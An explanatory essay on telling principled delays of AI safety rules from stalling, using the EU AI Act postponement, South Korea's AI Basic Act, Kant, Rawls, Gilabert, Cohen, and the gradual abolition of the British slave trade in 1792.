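# When gradual adoption of AI safety regulation is principled and when it is stalling

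## What does it mean to delay an AI safety rule?

In July 2026 the European Union postponed a central part of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk each use poses. The rules for AI systems in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

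The EU said that the rules could not work yet, not that they were a mistake. Governments and AI companies often make this argument, and it is hard to assess because it is sometimes true. For example, a safety test protects nobody if no laboratory can run it. But the argument is also convenient for anyone who would prefer that the rule never applied. People made the same argument in disputes over the gradual abolition of slavery and the desegregation of American schools, and philosophers, judges and economists have each developed ways to test it.

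A delay is principled if a real constraint requires it, it lasts no longer than the constraint, and the party asking for time works to remove the constraint in the meantime. The last condition matters because a party could otherwise prolong the constraint for years by doing nothing about it. Stalling is postponing an accepted obligation beyond what any real constraint requires, whether or not anyone intends it. An accepted obligation is a duty that the party asking for delay has already enacted, signed or publicly promised to meet. A principled delay can become stalling without any new decision, for example if a rule is postponed because standards are missing and its start date is not moved up once they arrive.

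### The forms delay takes

The simplest way for a government not to have a rule yet is to refuse to adopt it. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The veto did not postpone a deadline, because the bill had not become law and no deadline was in force.

A phase-in is a schedule, set when a rule is adopted, under which parts of the rule start to apply on different dates. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, was adopted with one. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) from August 2025. Most of the rest was scheduled to apply from August 2026.

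A postponement moves the start date of a rule that legislators have already adopted. The July 2026 change did this for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas. It also moved the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Postponing a law to 2027 differs from scheduling it for 2027 at the outset, because some firms have already spent money preparing for the earlier date and the people the law protects had reason to expect protection sooner.

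During a grace period, a rule applies but the penalties for breaking it do not. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The EU had a milder version, in which its duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could be fined for breaking them.

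Legislators can also exempt products already on sale. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that reached the market before the start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union calls this a "grace period" too, although it has an end date, 2 August 2030, only for systems intended for public authorities. Postponing the start date also widens the exemption, because systems that reach the market during the extra sixteen months become exempt too. By contrast, programs that generate images, sound or text and were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months to start marking their output as artificial, after which the duty applied to them.

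A start date can also depend on a condition. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the July 2026 law, would have started the high-risk rules six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards, guidelines or similar aids were available, and in any case by December 2027 or August 2028. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that its members replaced the condition with fixed dates to provide predictability and legal certainty. The final law adopted the Commission's latest possible dates as the fixed dates. A condition usefully ties the length of the delay to the obstacle, but someone has to certify that the condition has been met. Here that would have been the Commission, which was also responsible for writing some of the missing guidance.

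### Degrees of acceptance

Delaying a rule needs special justification only if someone has already accepted the rule, and acceptance comes in degrees. Enacted law is the firmest form because it has a text, a date and usually a penalty. A signed commitment is weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France. A public promise is weaker still, because whoever makes it chooses the wording and can reinterpret it. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people.

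The weakest commitments are principles that a party endorses in general terms. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy. The declaration contains no definite duty that a government could be late in fulfilling, so it does not by itself create an accepted obligation. A signatory would still find it awkward to argue later that AI safety is not a matter for governments.

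Supporting a delay is a change of position only for those who had accepted the rules. The legislature that adopted the high-risk rules and then postponed them has that change to explain. A company that opposed them from the start and lobbies to postpone them is being consistent, though it must still obey the law once it applies.

An opponent of an AI safety rule can argue that the danger is exaggerated or that the rule would cost more than the harm it prevents. A party that accepts the rule but wants to delay it has given up those arguments for as long as its acceptance stands. It has to show that something is in the way now, how long the obstacle will last, and what anyone is doing about it. In its proposal, the European Commission presented itself as a party that had accepted the rules. It called its amendments technical, a more efficient way to carry out rules "already agreed at political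 level", and gave this as a reason for not preparing an impact assessment.

Because the Commission declined to reopen the merits of the rules, it cannot use them to justify a delay. The legislators knew in 2024 that compliance would be expensive and judged it worthwhile, so that expense is a poor reason for delay two years later, though an expense they did not foresee is a better one. In the amending law, the European Union accordingly described a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributed it to the late arrival of the standards and authorities.

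### Four kinds of constraint

Parties cite feasibility constraints as obstacles. These are facts about technology, institutions, cost or politics that make a rule impossible or much harder to carry out now.

A constraint is technical when nobody has a reliable way to do what the rule requires or to check that it has been done. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so developers need an agreed method of showing that theirs are. Harmonised standards were meant to provide such methods. These are European technical standards, and authorities presume that a product which meets one also meets the legal requirement it covers. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

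Institutional constraints concern the bodies that have to run the rule. In the EU, some national authorities were not set up in time, and neither were enough of the organisations that check products before sale. South Korea has its authority but has struggled to explain the law to firms. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), in the Korean trade paper *Electronic Times*, reports that firms were still confused eight months after the law took effect, despite detailed guidelines. Of 461 online enquiries to the ministry's help desk, 212 concerned the duty to be transparent about AI, which includes labelling AI-generated content. Firms were also unsure which systems count as "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of high-risk.

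An economic constraint exists where firms could comply, but only at a cost that they cannot bear or that would be much lower later. A small company that has to guess what the AI Act requires before the standards exist may pay for compliance twice. The European Commission estimated that its whole package, of which the delay was only one part, could save roughly €297 million to €433 million. Those savings are significant and show that waiting was cheaper for those who had to comply, but spread over a continent, they hardly show that the original date was impossible. The estimate also leaves out any harm the delay does to the people the rules protect.

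Political constraints are the hardest to judge. A government may lack the votes for a rule, or it may fear that its own industry will fall behind because other countries will not adopt the same rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. It disputes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that deregulation makes a country safer. It concludes that trading oversight for speed fails even as national security policy. If that is right, the race is a much weaker constraint than governments say it is. Political constraints are also hard to judge because they consist of people's choices, and whoever cites the constraint may be one of the people choosing. For example, a minister who says that parliament will never pass a rule may belong to the party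 that is blocking it.

An obstacle is a self-made constraint if the party citing it created it or could remove it, and such constraints can fall under any of the four headings. For example, EU member states were responsible for naming the missing national authorities, and their governments sit in the Council, which adopted the postponement together with Parliament. The headings also overlap. Deciding what a standard should contain is a technical problem, but a committee that misses its deadlines is an institutional problem, and fixing it may take only more staff and money. It is therefore useful to ask who could remove any given constraint.

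Someone can accept that a practical obstacle exists and still think a delay is too broad, because the obstacle may block only part of the rule. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, two EU privacy bodies, accepted that the AI Act had practical problems that needed attention. But they asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible.

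### Why motive is left out of the definition

In ordinary speech, "stalling" suggests that someone is deliberately delaying a rule because they never want it to apply. The definition above is based only on the delay's effects, whatever the intent. It departs from ordinary usage for two reasons.

The motives for delaying a rule are hidden and usually mixed. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, traces the European postponement both to sustained pressure from industry and to worry that the EU would not have its guidance ready in time. There is no way to tell how much each contributed. When the European Parliament adopted its position on the proposal, 569 members voted in favour. Some may have wanted workable rules and others weaker ones, but their votes don't reveal which.

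The other reason is that a sincere party can stall. A regulator may honestly believe that firms are unprepared and extend the grace period by a year. The firms learn that deadlines can change and don't prepare, so the regulator, still sincere, extends it again. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but the people the rule should protect are as unprotected as if someone had. Conversely, a lobbyist who detests a rule may correctly point out that a standard is missing. A delay that ends when the standard arrives is principled, even if the lobbyist wanted a longer one.

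South Korea's AI Act shows how a delay can be judged by the government's conduct. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree that fills in the law's details, Min quotes the science ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min concludes that the government meant to neutralise the law, and notes that the largest fine is only about 22,500 dollars. Min may well be right about the ministry's aims. But the ministry has since run a help desk and published guidelines, and according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), a newspaper report from Seoul, the government has begun revising its criteria for high-impact AI, aiming for January 2027 and promising them by the middle of that year at the latest. A principled delay requires this kind of work on the rules. However, a grace period of "at least"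 a year has no fixed end. If fines remain suspended well after firms have clear criteria, the delay will have become stalling, whatever the ministry wanted in 2025.

"Stalling" describes the delay, even when the people seeking it are honest. How much blame they deserve is a separate question that depends a good deal on their motives. Evidence of motive also helps with prediction, since a party that never wanted the rule is more likely to ask for another year.

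Openly changing one's mind about a rule is neither principled delay nor stalling, though it can look like delay. The AI Act originally obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. In the July 2026 law, the European Union reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, arguing that the stricter version did not suit every company and burdened small ones. When the Commission had proposed dropping the duty on companies altogether, the EDPB argued for keeping one, and both sides debated the question on its merits. The law sets no later date for the stricter duty to return, so that duty has not been delayed.

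Some critics of the AI Act wanted more substantive changes. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. A newly elected government that inherits a rule it dislikes is in a similar position. It can repeal or amend the rule, but then it has to win a public argument about the rule's merits. If it keeps postponing the rule instead, it gets most of the effect of a repeal without holding a vote on one.

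## When does political philosophy allow a duty to be carried out later?

A party that accepts a duty but wants to carry it out later needs a reason for waiting that does not undermine the duty. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a careful account of such reasons in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war permanently.

### Kant's permission to wait

The essay opens like a treaty, with six "preliminary articles" prohibiting practices that obstruct peace. Three of them bind at once, whatever the circumstances. States may not sign a peace treaty while secretly reserving a ground for a future war (Article 1), interfere by force in another state's government (Article 5), or fight by methods that destroy all later trust, such as using assassins and poisoners (Article 6). The other three allow some leeway in timing. States may not acquire one another by inheritance,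 exchange, purchase or gift (Article 2), must eventually abolish standing armies (Article 3), and may not borrow to fund power struggles abroad (Article 4).

Kant uses Article 2 to explain why a state may delay carrying out a duty. Suppose one state has acquired another by inheritance. It must give the other state its freedom back, but doing so immediately might harm the people it is meant to free, which could defeat the purpose of the rule. The state may therefore wait, but it may not put the restoration off "to a nonexistent date", in the translation quoted in *Kant on Permissive Law* (Brecher and Hirsch, 2025).

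This reason for waiting applies only when the delay serves the purpose of the rule. Cost or inconvenience to the state that must obey does not count. For example, a regulator could use this reason to postpone a safety test if the only available version gave false results, since a worthless certificate could lead people to trust a dangerous system. The regulator could not use it to protect companies' sales.

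Kant also limits the permission to what a state has already acquired, which it may keep for a while. The ban on new acquisitions applies immediately. Even the old acquisitions qualify only if everyone regarded them as lawful at the time. By this standard, the European Union's exemption for high-risk AI systems already on the market in August 2026 is easier to defend than its decision to let companies add more exempt systems for another sixteen months. The analogy is loose because selling an AI system, unlike annexing a country, is not wrong in itself.

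Reformers may likewise leave an unjust constitution in place for a time if sudden change could bring anarchy, because a defective legal order is better than none. Brecher and Hirsch read the passage as permitting this only while waiting is necessary for the change to succeed, and as imposing a duty to work for reform. A principled delay has to meet much the same conditions.

Many statutes forbid something and then list exceptions. Kant complained that lawmakers arrive at such lists by "groping among cases that come up", and he wanted the conditions for waiting written into the prohibition from the start. A phase-in comes closer to this than a postponement that legislators add when the deadline is near and lobbying is most intense.

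### A tolerated wrong or a permitted act

Such rules are called "permissive laws", and scholars disagree about whether someone who relies on one is still doing wrong. The Kant scholar Reinhard Brandt proposed what was long the usual reading, that a permissive law provisionally tolerates something that remains forbidden. Brecher and Hirsch think it grants a real licence, so that waiting is not wrong while the conditions hold but is forbidden once they lapse.

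Brecher and Hirsch argue mainly on logical grounds that the prohibition and the permission belong to a single law, which cannot both forbid an act and allow people to violate the prohibition. They point out that Kant denied that these permissions are exceptions to "the rule of right". The passage on constitutions is awkward for them because Kant lets "a situation of public right afflicted with injustice" continue, which sounds like toleration. They answer that he permits only a delay in making the change, and only so far as the remedy itself requires.

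The dispute matters to the people who go unprotected during a delay. If the delay is a tolerated wrong, the government presumably owes them something for it, such as an apology or compensation. A licence to wait does not show that the government owes them nothing, and a distinction in *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), by the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert, helps to explain why. People sometimes call a state of affairs unjust because it falls short of the morally best one, and sometimes because someone failed to bring about a better one that they could and should have brought about. Someone whom a biased hiring program rejects during a justified delay suffers an injustice in the first sense, even if no official has acted unjustly. The government therefore still has reason to limit the damage, for example by handling complaints under existing discrimination law.

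### The test for a transitional step

Kant's permission to delay a duty gives little guidance on what to do first. That question belongs to nonideal theory, the part of political philosophy that deals with societies where just arrangements do not yet exist or people do not obey them. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls discussed it as a matter of foreign policy for a reasonably just liberal country. Like Kant, he treated some duties as non-negotiable. He held that every state must respect people's freedom from slavery and the safety of ethnic groups from mass murder, whether or not these rights have local support.

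Rawls proposed a test for policies meant to bring about a just order over the long term. They must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. The philosopher A. John Simmons developed the test in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), and Hendrix (2010) explains it in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* A policy is permissible if it does not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply, though Hendrix says that neither Rawls nor Simmons defines this very precisely. It is possible if there is some hope of getting it adopted under current political conditions, and effective if it is likely to move society in the right direction. Simmons also expects reformers to deal with more grievous injustices before lesser ones.

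A policy can pass only part of this test. For example, a legislature might want independent testing of all hiring software but have too few testers to do it and too few votes to require it.

- It could let companies certify their own software without showing any evidence. That wrongs nobody and would pass easily, but it hardly brings independent testing closer.
- It could ban hiring software until enough testers exist. That would protect applicants, but the bill might have no chance of passing.
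- It could win over employers by permanently exempting software that screens temporary workers. The bill would pass and most applicants would gain, but the legislature would have traded away the interests of people who are already badly placed.
- It could require testing for the largest employers now and set a date for the others, while paying to train more testers. This plausibly passes all three parts.

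Simmons counts a policy as effective only as part of a strategy for ending injustice completely. A policy that is worse in the short run can therefore be effective, and a quick gain can be ineffective if it blocks later ones.

In Gilabert's diagram, a society is at P and cannot directly reach the best outcome, R. It can move to Q or to S. S is better than Q, but the society can reach R only through Q. A reformer who looks only one step ahead chooses S and never reaches R.

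Someone who wants to stall can use the same diagram and present every postponement as the detour through Q. Gilabert warns that a detour may violate basic rights, carry a serious risk of catastrophe, or become so entrenched that nobody ever moves on. Entrenchment is the obvious danger when a government postpones a safety rule, because companies build products and business plans that assume the rule isn't there, and each year they have more to lose if it is introduced.

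If a governing party may also count its own reluctance as a reason why a rule is not "politically possible", any rule it dislikes will fail the test. Following Rawls, Simmons separates two kinds of obstacle to justice: unfavourable conditions, such as poverty or inherited traditions, and deliberate non-compliance by people who know what justice requires. Hendrix thinks the two usually work together, because self-interested groups can block reform only while many other people hold mistaken beliefs.

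### Steering by a distant goal

Simmons's version of the test requires reformers to know roughly where their steps lead. The political philosopher David Wiens argues in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014) that they usually cannot know this.

Wiens starts from the production possibility frontier, which in economics marks the limit of what an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. He adds other inputs that reforms need, such as institutional capacity, technology and people's motivation. A society can convert one resource into another only within limits, and whatever it uses for one reform is unavailable for the next. In his example, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society that could obtain any one of these may therefore be unable to obtain them all together. AI regulation may well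 have this problem, since standards committees, testing laboratories and enforcement authorities all recruit from the same small pool of experts.

The model describes a possible world at a given time by four things, written ⟨r, v, c, s⟩: the stock of resources (r), the ways of converting one resource into another (v), the causal processes by which people use resources to change society (c), and social conditions (s). The possible worlds that now have the same r, v, c and s as the actual world form the "constraint set". A future condition is feasible only if it comes about in at least one of these worlds.

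The ideal world is the best of all possible worlds, while the best feasible world is the best one in the constraint set. If the ideal world is outside the set, it starts from different conditions, and there is no particular reason to expect the path to it to ever meet the path to the best feasible world. If the ideal world is inside the set, it is the best feasible world and worth aiming at. But we can't assume that it is inside, and Wiens thinks that working this out for a distant and radical goal exceeds human cognitive capacity.

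Getting as close as possible to the ideal is not always the best alternative either. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition of an optimum cannot be met, meeting all the others is not necessarily the next best option. Gilabert quotes the economist Amartya Sen's example of a person who prefers red wine to white but may prefer either one to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. Wiens concludes that reformers should instead study actual failures, find their causes and choose remedies that leave room for further improvement.

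Simmons replies that without a goal, reformers cannot measure success and may settle for a modest improvement that closes off a much larger one. Wiens accepts that this can happen, but he blames limited foresight, which affects people with a goal just as much. Gilabert answers that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the future, especially since leaving things as they are has uncertain consequences too. He adds that the principles behind an ideal help people see which resemblances to it matter. For example, a wine drinker who prefers red but knows that consistency of taste matters more than colour will not choose a mixture of red and white over plain white just because the mixture looks more like red.

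Wiens seems to have the stronger argument about remote and radical ideals, but an accepted obligation is rarely one of those. A law that requires companies to test hiring software by a certain date is a limited reform, and Wiens allows that people may be able to judge the feasibility of limited reforms over the short to medium term. His objection does more damage to a grander argument for delay, that a country should hold back its own AI rules until the world agrees on a common set, because nobody can show that waiting would lead to that agreement.

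### Hard and soft constraints

In Wiens's model, an outcome is either inside the frontier or outside it, but Gilabert and the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith think that feasibility usually comes in degrees. In *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (2010), Lawford-Smith defends both a yes-or-no sense of feasibility and a comparative sense, in which one proposal is more feasible than another.

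In the yes-or-no sense, as Gilabert defines it, an agent has the power to bring about an outcome in certain circumstances if the agent is able to try and the outcome would occur if they did. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule outcomes out in this sense. For example, no policy can give every citizen more than the average income. A supposed duty that conflicts with a hard constraint has no force.

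Soft constraints are economic, institutional or cultural. They make success less likely without making it impossible, and they change over time. Lawford-Smith observes that people could once have asked whether emancipating slaves was feasible, and we now know that it was. A soft constraint does not cancel a duty, though it can affect what someone should do, all things considered.

The probabilities matter because people have to choose between strategies. Gilabert describes strikers who must decide whether to demand a raise of 10% or 20%. If the smaller demand has a 90% chance of success and the larger one a 30% chance, the expected raises are 9% and 6%, and workers in severe need have a further reason to choose the safer demand. But a low probability of success does not by itself remove a duty. If a psychopath credibly threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled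 deck, you still have a duty to draw a card, even though your chance of success is one in 52.

Gilabert advises against choosing a cut-off that turns probabilities into a yes or no, because it hides differences that people need to see. Governments apply such a cut-off when they announce that a deadline "is not feasible". It would be more informative to say how likely the rule is to work by that date if everyone concerned tried, and which parts would work anyway. Late standards, unstaffed authorities and a lack of votes are soft constraints. A rule that required developers to prove that a chatbot could never give a harmful answer might face a hard constraint.

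Wiens objects that ordinary speakers do not use "feasible" in this way. When Nigeria's president, Goodluck Jonathan, said that 2017 was not feasible as the start of an African free trade area, he did not mean that this date would break the laws of logic or physics. There are also absolute limits on how much money or institutional capacity anyone can obtain, even if those limits are hard to find. The objection is fair, and it matters most when a duty has a date. A country with no testing laboratories can build some within a few years but not within three weeks. The same obstacle is in effect hard for a near date and soft for a later one, so a party that cites it should say when it expects the obstacle to end.

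### Duties to make a rule feasible

People can work to change soft constraints. Gilabert uses "dynamic duties" for duties to change present circumstances so that an outcome becomes achievable, or more achievable, later. In one of his examples, the labour movement, workers without political power could not secure minimum pay or safe workplaces, so they campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for both.

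A dynamic duty applies now, even when the main duty cannot yet be carried out. A government without trained inspectors cannot inspect anything this year, but it can hire and train them, and it is already in breach if it does not. This makes the excuse of infeasibility much easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a ministry advertised the jobs, even though they often cannot tell whether a rule would have worked on its original date.

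Gilabert also counts ignorance as a soft constraint. If nobody has a reliable test for some dangerous ability in an AI model, a developer that has promised to test for it has a duty to help with the research needed to create one rather than wait.

Wiens thinks the idea of a dynamic duty makes no sense, because if a series of steps leads to an outcome, the outcome is already feasible and the duty to take the steps is an ordinary one. Gilabert considers a similar objection and calls the difference merely terminological, since people naturally talk both of acquiring a new ability and of already being able to reach an end by stages. On either view, the party has to start now. One practical advantage of Wiens's usage is that a government could not call a rule infeasible merely because preparing for it takes two years.

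It is harder to say how fast a party must work. Preparation uses money and staff that other duties also need, and Gilabert doubts there is a formula for weighing these competing demands. He suggests comparing the expected value of each path, including its moral costs, and giving more weight to the worst outcomes when the stakes are very high. For a safety rule against severe harms, this approach favours spending heavily on preparation.

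### Unwillingness is not inability

Someone who could perform a duty but does not want to may claim to be unable to. The philosopher David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that people have no duty to do what they cannot do, but denies that they escape a duty because they cannot bring themselves to want to do it. For example, people who are too selfish to look for a litter bin still ought not to drop litter.

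Gilabert thinks the litterers are a poor example of people who cannot will something, because they are just unwilling. A better example is Pedro, who is so afraid of spiders that he cannot decide to brush one away from a helpless friend. Pedro may really lack the ability, and he should call someone else. However, Estlund and Gilabert agree about the litterers, and governments and companies that ask for more time are much more like the litterers than like Pedro.

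Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood include this point in their definition of feasibility. As Wiens reports it, an outcome is feasible if it is sufficiently likely to come about given that the relevant agents try. A refusal to try therefore cannot make anything infeasible. For example, an AI company may say it has no time to test a model before release, but if it were really trying to test the model, it would delay the release to make time.

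People's expected unwillingness to do their duty matters to others who have to plan around it. Schmidtz, in *A Realistic Political Ideal*, discusses Estlund's example of the Carens Market, an imagined economy in which people earn market incomes and taxes then equalize them. If people would slack off under such a system, that may be a good reason not to introduce it, but in Estlund's view it does not refute the claim that they ought to work. Schmidtz thinks this point has limits, but it fits the ordinary case of a parliament that expects companies to ignore a rule until someone can fine them. The parliament may have a reason to wait for the enforcement authority, but the companies cannot cite their own future disobedience as a reason to delay.

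People and institutions sometimes also have to plan around their own weaknesses. Gilabert imagines Celeste, a gifted party leader who has good reason to fear that more years in power will corrupt her. It may be right for her to step down, but she should also strengthen her resolve and press for party rules that make corruption harder. Similarly, a legislature that knows it gives in to lobbying has a reason to make its deadlines hard to change.

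Wiens points out that even decent agents may hold back because the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate. This seems to have happened to international economic cooperation between the two world wars. Governments and AI companies describe their competition this way when they say they would accept stricter rules if their rivals did.

*Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) shows that a party's duty when others do not do their part depends on what it can achieve alone. In one example, Sandra is rich and lives among people who give nothing to the poor. She should probably give more than her fair share, because each gift helps someone. In another, Jason would be the only person at a protest that needs a crowd, so he may have no duty to go. Valentini suggests that people must do what is reasonably within their power.

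Most safety rules put a country in Sandra's position. For example, testing hiring software protects local applicants whatever other countries do. A rule meant to slow the worldwide development of dangerous models may leave a country closer to Jason's position, but Jason can try to gather a crowd. Similarly, a government that says it cannot act alone has a dynamic duty to seek an agreement with other countries, and it is fair to ask what it has proposed.

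### Cohen's kidnapper

Even a real obstacle may be unavailable as an excuse to the party that put it there. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen explained why in his 1991 lectures "Incentives, Inequality, and Community", with an argument about a kidnapping:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay.
3. Therefore the parents should pay.

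A friend of the family could offer this argument as sensible advice. If the kidnapper presents it to the parents, the premises are still true and the conclusion is just as reasonable, but the argument does not justify his demand, because the second premise is true only because he makes it true. The parents can ask why he will not return the child without payment, and he has no answer that they should accept.

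Cohen was criticizing the case for low taxes on high earners. Its defenders argue that talented people work harder when taxes are low and that the poor benefit from the extra production. An economist can make this argument without embarrassment, but high earners who make it to the poor are talking about their own choices, and the poor can ask them why they would work less if taxes were higher. Cohen held that an argument fully justifies a policy only if any member of society could put it to any other. Gilabert similarly regards the belief that talented people need unequal rewards as a soft constraint that people commonly present as a fixed fact.

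In general, speakers cannot justify a policy to others by citing a fact that they themselves make true, unless they can also justify making it true. Cohen accepted, for example, that unusually burdensome work may deserve extra pay, and that people may give their own interests some special weight. A company may likewise have had a good reason for creating an obstacle, for instance if it moved its safety staff to deal with an emergency.

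Suppose a company has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and then moves its testers to product development. It argues that it needs another year because the tests require qualified staff and it has none. A reporter could accept each step of this argument, but the shortage is a self-made constraint. The people whom an untested model might harm can ask why the company has no testers, and the company can't justify the shortage to them by saying it preferred to have its testers build products.

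Governments do the same when they cite gaps in their own administration. Suppose an EU state has missed the deadline for naming its AI Act authority, and a minister tells job applicants that the law cannot protect them yet. The applicants can ask why the government still has not named one.

The kidnapper argument does not prove that the original deadline must stand. Perhaps the parents should pay, since they want their child back. If no authority exists to answer companies' questions or check their systems, applying the rule on time may achieve little and may penalise the companies that prepared. A legislature might then be right to postpone the deadline, but the governments that caused this gap would still have no justification for the delay. They owe the people left unprotected a delay no longer than it takes to close the gap.

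Self-made constraints also differ in how easily their makers can undo them. The kidnapper can release the child at any moment, but a company that dismissed its testers last year needs time to rebuild a trained team. It is unable to test now, though it is at fault for the earlier choice. It is reasonable to give the company only as much time as it needs to rebuild the team, and to hold it responsible for the harm that results in the meantime. Courts face the same problem when people have made themselves unable to provide what they owe.

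### Bodies that do not control all their members

A government can reply that, unlike the kidnapper, it is made up of many people whom it does not control, so the obstacle is not really its own doing. This reply is stronger for a union of states.

This reply is partly right. Lawford-Smith devotes part of her thesis to whether the two senses of feasibility apply to groups as well as to individuals, and Gilabert's example of strikers shows why the question arises. Workers have to join a strike and keep it going before it can win anything, and some would rather let others take the risk. The union can therefore fail even if most of its members are willing. Similarly, the European Commission cannot appoint a national regulator, and a member state that named its authority on time did not make its neighbours late. Both can cite the missing authorities as an obstacle they did not create.

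The reply fails when the speaker represents the people responsible. When late governments vote in the Council for a postponement because authorities are missing, they are citing their own failure to name them. If ten governments are late, each could truthfully say that naming its own authority would not have solved the problem, since nine would still be missing. But the ten together cause the problem, and each could at least have protected its own residents.

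Control also comes in degrees. A company's board can give its staff orders, set their budgets and dismiss them, so it has little excuse if the sales department doesn't wait for the safety tests. A prime minister without a majority has much less power over parliament, but can still introduce a bill and argue for it in public. The less control a body has, the more its excuse depends on whether it used that control. The Commission, for example, can take a member state to court for failing to carry out EU law.

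The body also knew its own limitations when it accepted the duty. A union of 27 states that sets one deadline for every member to have an authority in place can expect some to miss it, and can allow for this in the schedule or arrange help for the slower states. Ordinary lateness is therefore a weaker excuse than an obstacle nobody could have foreseen.

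## What did gradualism do in the abolition of slavery and in school desegregation?

In April 1792 the House of Commons resolved for the first time that Britain should end its slave trade, but gradually. The trade continued for another fifteen years, and historians still disagree about whether adding "gradually" caused the delay.

### The Commons debate of 1792

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wanted to stop British ships from carrying captives out of Africa, but he was not proposing to free the people already enslaved in Britain's Caribbean colonies. The Commons defeated his first motion in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. By the time he tried again, on 2 April 1792, the public had sent in 508 petitions, according to *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* (1792), a printed report of the speeches.

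Henry Dundas, the home secretary, told the Commons that he had long opposed the slave trade but doubted "the prudence or practicability" of ending it at once. He argued that Parliament owed planters and their creditors some consideration because it had invited them to invest in the West Indies. Foreign ships might also defeat a sudden ban by continuing to bring captives to the islands through neutral ports. He said that if Parliament first encouraged births among enslaved people, educated their children and phased out hereditary slavery, planters would learn from experience that they did not need captives from Africa.

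Dundas assured the planters that such reforms usually turned out better than people feared. Merchants in Liverpool and Bristol had predicted ruin when Parliament regulated conditions on slave ships, and one of their representatives now admitted that the alarm had been groundless. Dundas's opponents could have cited the same example as a reason to distrust traders who predict ruin and ask for more time.

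Charles James Fox, the opposition leader, replied that Wilberforce's motion did not mention a date, so members who wanted abolition at any time could vote for it and settle the timing later. He said that after the defeat of 1791 people had talked of a more moderate measure, but nobody had proposed one in the year since. He also objected that Dundas wanted Parliament to reform the islands first, which it might not be able to do, when it could end the trade directly. William Pitt, the prime minister and a close friend of Dundas, warned that people who put off a reform until "a thousand favourable circumstances unite together" may wait for ever.

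The Commons inserted "gradually" by 193 votes to 125 and passed the amended motion by 230 to 85. The historian Stephen Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, takes the figure of 230 from the *Parliamentary History*. The printed report gives 238 votes in favour, but its stated majority of 145 matches only 230.

Three weeks later Dundas proposed a timetable. British traders would stop supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies in 1793, which would have ended almost half the trade, and to British colonies in 1800. Other members wanted the supply to British colonies to end sooner. The Commons rejected 1793 and 1795, then chose 1 January 1796 by 151 votes to 132. Dundas thought this too soon and left others to draft the bill.

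The House of Lords never voted on the plan. The peers decided by 63 votes to 36 to hold their own inquiry, although the Commons had spent years collecting evidence. They heard witnesses for six days, postponed the inquiry to the next session and had abandoned it by 1794, when Britain was at war with France. In March 1796 the Commons defeated another abolition bill by 74 votes to 70. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, by 100 votes to 36 in the Lords and 283 to 16 in the Commons. From 1793 until the trade ended, British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans into slavery.

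### Did the word "gradually" delay abolition?

In 2021 Edinburgh's council added a plaque to the city's Dundas monument that blames Dundas for the enslavement of more than half a million Africans. After someone removed it, the council put up a replacement in March 2024, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Dundas relative hits out at farce after replacement plaque installed* (2024).

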